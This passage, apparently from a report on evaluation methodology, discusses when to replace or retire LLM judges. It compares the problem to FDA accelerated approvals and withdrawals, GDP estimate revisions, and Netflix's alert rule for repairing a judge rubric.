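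When one judge replaces another, the overlap is the set of old cases that both have scored. Zhang and Yang would reject a new judge if more than half of its scores are identical. They would rescore the old cases if the two judges' rankings differ from each other more than each judge's own rankings change between two readings. They would fit a new correction if the judges disagree on pass or fail in more than 10% of cases.

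In all three replacements of open-weight judges studied, the ranking changed more than a second reading by the same judge would explain, so it is safest to plan for rescoring.

The set of items that both judges score should include plenty of ordinary cases. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two judges disagreed about whether an item passed on 12.5% of 48 items chosen for the test, but on 33% of a larger set. A correction fitted to the 48 items reduced the disagreement on the larger set to 19%. The small test correctly showed that the new judge needed a correction but badly understated how much.

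The expiry date is there because people forget to take down old judged values. Once it passes, a value lapses unless somebody renews it, ideally with fresh labels. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation template for model judges, has users state how often they should re-evaluate their judge, and that interval could set the expiry date.

### Drugs approved on early evidence

US drug regulators have a formal version of this procedure. Under *accelerated approval*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. The maker must then run a *confirmatory trial* to test whether patients live longer or better.

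Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that the FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 because it shrank tumours in people whose lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial compared it with standard chemotherapy in 724 people. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with chemotherapy. Zepzelca combined with another drug reached 10.9 months, which did not count as longer survival than with chemotherapy. The maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the results on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September.

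The FDA withdrew only that use. Zepzelca is still approved as a maintenance treatment alongside another drug, because a separate trial supports it. Similarly, a judge that fails on refunds may still be good enough for technical faults, if the team has tested it on them.

The U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions* lets the FDA set conditions in advance. The agency can require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it can set enrolment targets and a completion date. Makers have to report progress about every 180 days, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure if the maker does not pursue the trial diligently or if the trial fails to confirm the benefit. The second ground was already in the 2013 edition of the Code. In practice, officials first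 discuss their concerns with the maker, which may then ask for the withdrawal itself (FDA draft guidance, quoted in PharmTech's *FDA Releases Guidance on Accelerated Approvals*). Jazz did so. The draft dates from December 2024, and Clinical Leader reported in May 2026 that the FDA had not yet published a final version.

Withdrawal can still take years. In May 2026, FDA's *Withdrawn* listed 31 cancer uses that had lost accelerated approval. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years, and the longest was more than 12. Zepzelca took over six years, nearly all spent waiting for the trial's results.

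Promised studies can also stall. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that the maker ran a further safety study. By autumn 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably caused by the drug. The study concerned safety, not a surrogate endpoint, but evaluators face a similar problem. A promise to collect real labels later does little if the judged score stays published regardless, so the team should start collecting them before it publishes the score.

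The comparison has limits. A drug is still the same substance when its trial ends six years later, but a team may replace its agent several times before real results arrive, so the team needs results that come quickly or apply to a whole class of changes. The FDA is independent of the company that profits from the drug, while AI developers often run their own judges and decide when to stop using them. The FDA also withdrew approval for a use of Zepzelca but kept tumour shrinkage as a basis for approving other drugs. A judge that has misled a team about one agent deserves more suspicion than the FDA showed towards tumour shrinkage, because the same judge will probably grade the next agent.

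### GDP estimates that change as data arrive

Gross domestic product (GDP) is a closer match for routine reporting. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates for each quarter, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. The first comes out before some of the last month's data on trade and inventories are available, so the bureau fills the gaps with assumptions, which it publishes and then replaces as the data arrive. Annual updates bring in fuller sources, and a comprehensive revision about every five years can also change definitions and methods.

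The revisions can be large. In January 2009, the bureau first estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it revised the figure to 6.2%, partly because businesses had added less to their inventories than it had assumed. By July 2011 the figure was 8.9%. Congress passed a major stimulus law between the first two estimates, so it acted on a figure that made the recession look much milder than it was.

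AI evaluators could copy two of the bureau's habits. It revises its estimates on a schedule that users know, and they don't treat a routine revision as an admission of failure. When it changes a method, it recalculates earlier years where its sources allow, so that the series stays comparable.

But early and late GDP estimates are meant to measure the same quantity, whereas a judge may be measuring politeness when the company wants to know whether faults were fixed. A system trained on a judge's scores also effectively tailors its output to that judge, while businesses don't write their accounts to fit the bureau's assumptions. And the missing GDP data nearly always arrive eventually, but the team may never get real results for a version it dropped.

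### Netflix's rule for repairing a judge

No AI evaluator appears to have published a rule for retiring a model judge once real outcomes exist. The closest is a rule for repairing one, from Netflix's work on recommendation explanations. As Kong and colleagues describe it, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations a week, and the majority verdict serves as the real label. The researchers score the judge and each rater against that verdict. They raise an alert if

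judge's score < raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

An alert leads to a revised rubric, which a person must approve. Netflix keeps the old rubric in case the new one is worse. The judge stayed above the limit throughout the five-week A/B test, so the alert has never gone off in live use.

The limit falls in a hard week because raters disagree more. This is reasonable, but it makes the limit loosest when the labels are least reliable. The judge must score 0.87 if three raters score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, but only 0.59 if they score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. A team that adopted the rule could also set a fixed minimum and stop using the judge if it scored below that, whatever the raters' scores.

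The weekly reviews also found problems that the alert would miss. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing or oddly phrased. Because the raters and the judge were following the same guidelines, they could agree perfectly and both miss this. Netflix responds by rewriting the guidelines and tuning the judge again. That changes what both of them measure, so a break needs to be marked between the old and new scores even if the agreement rate didn't change.
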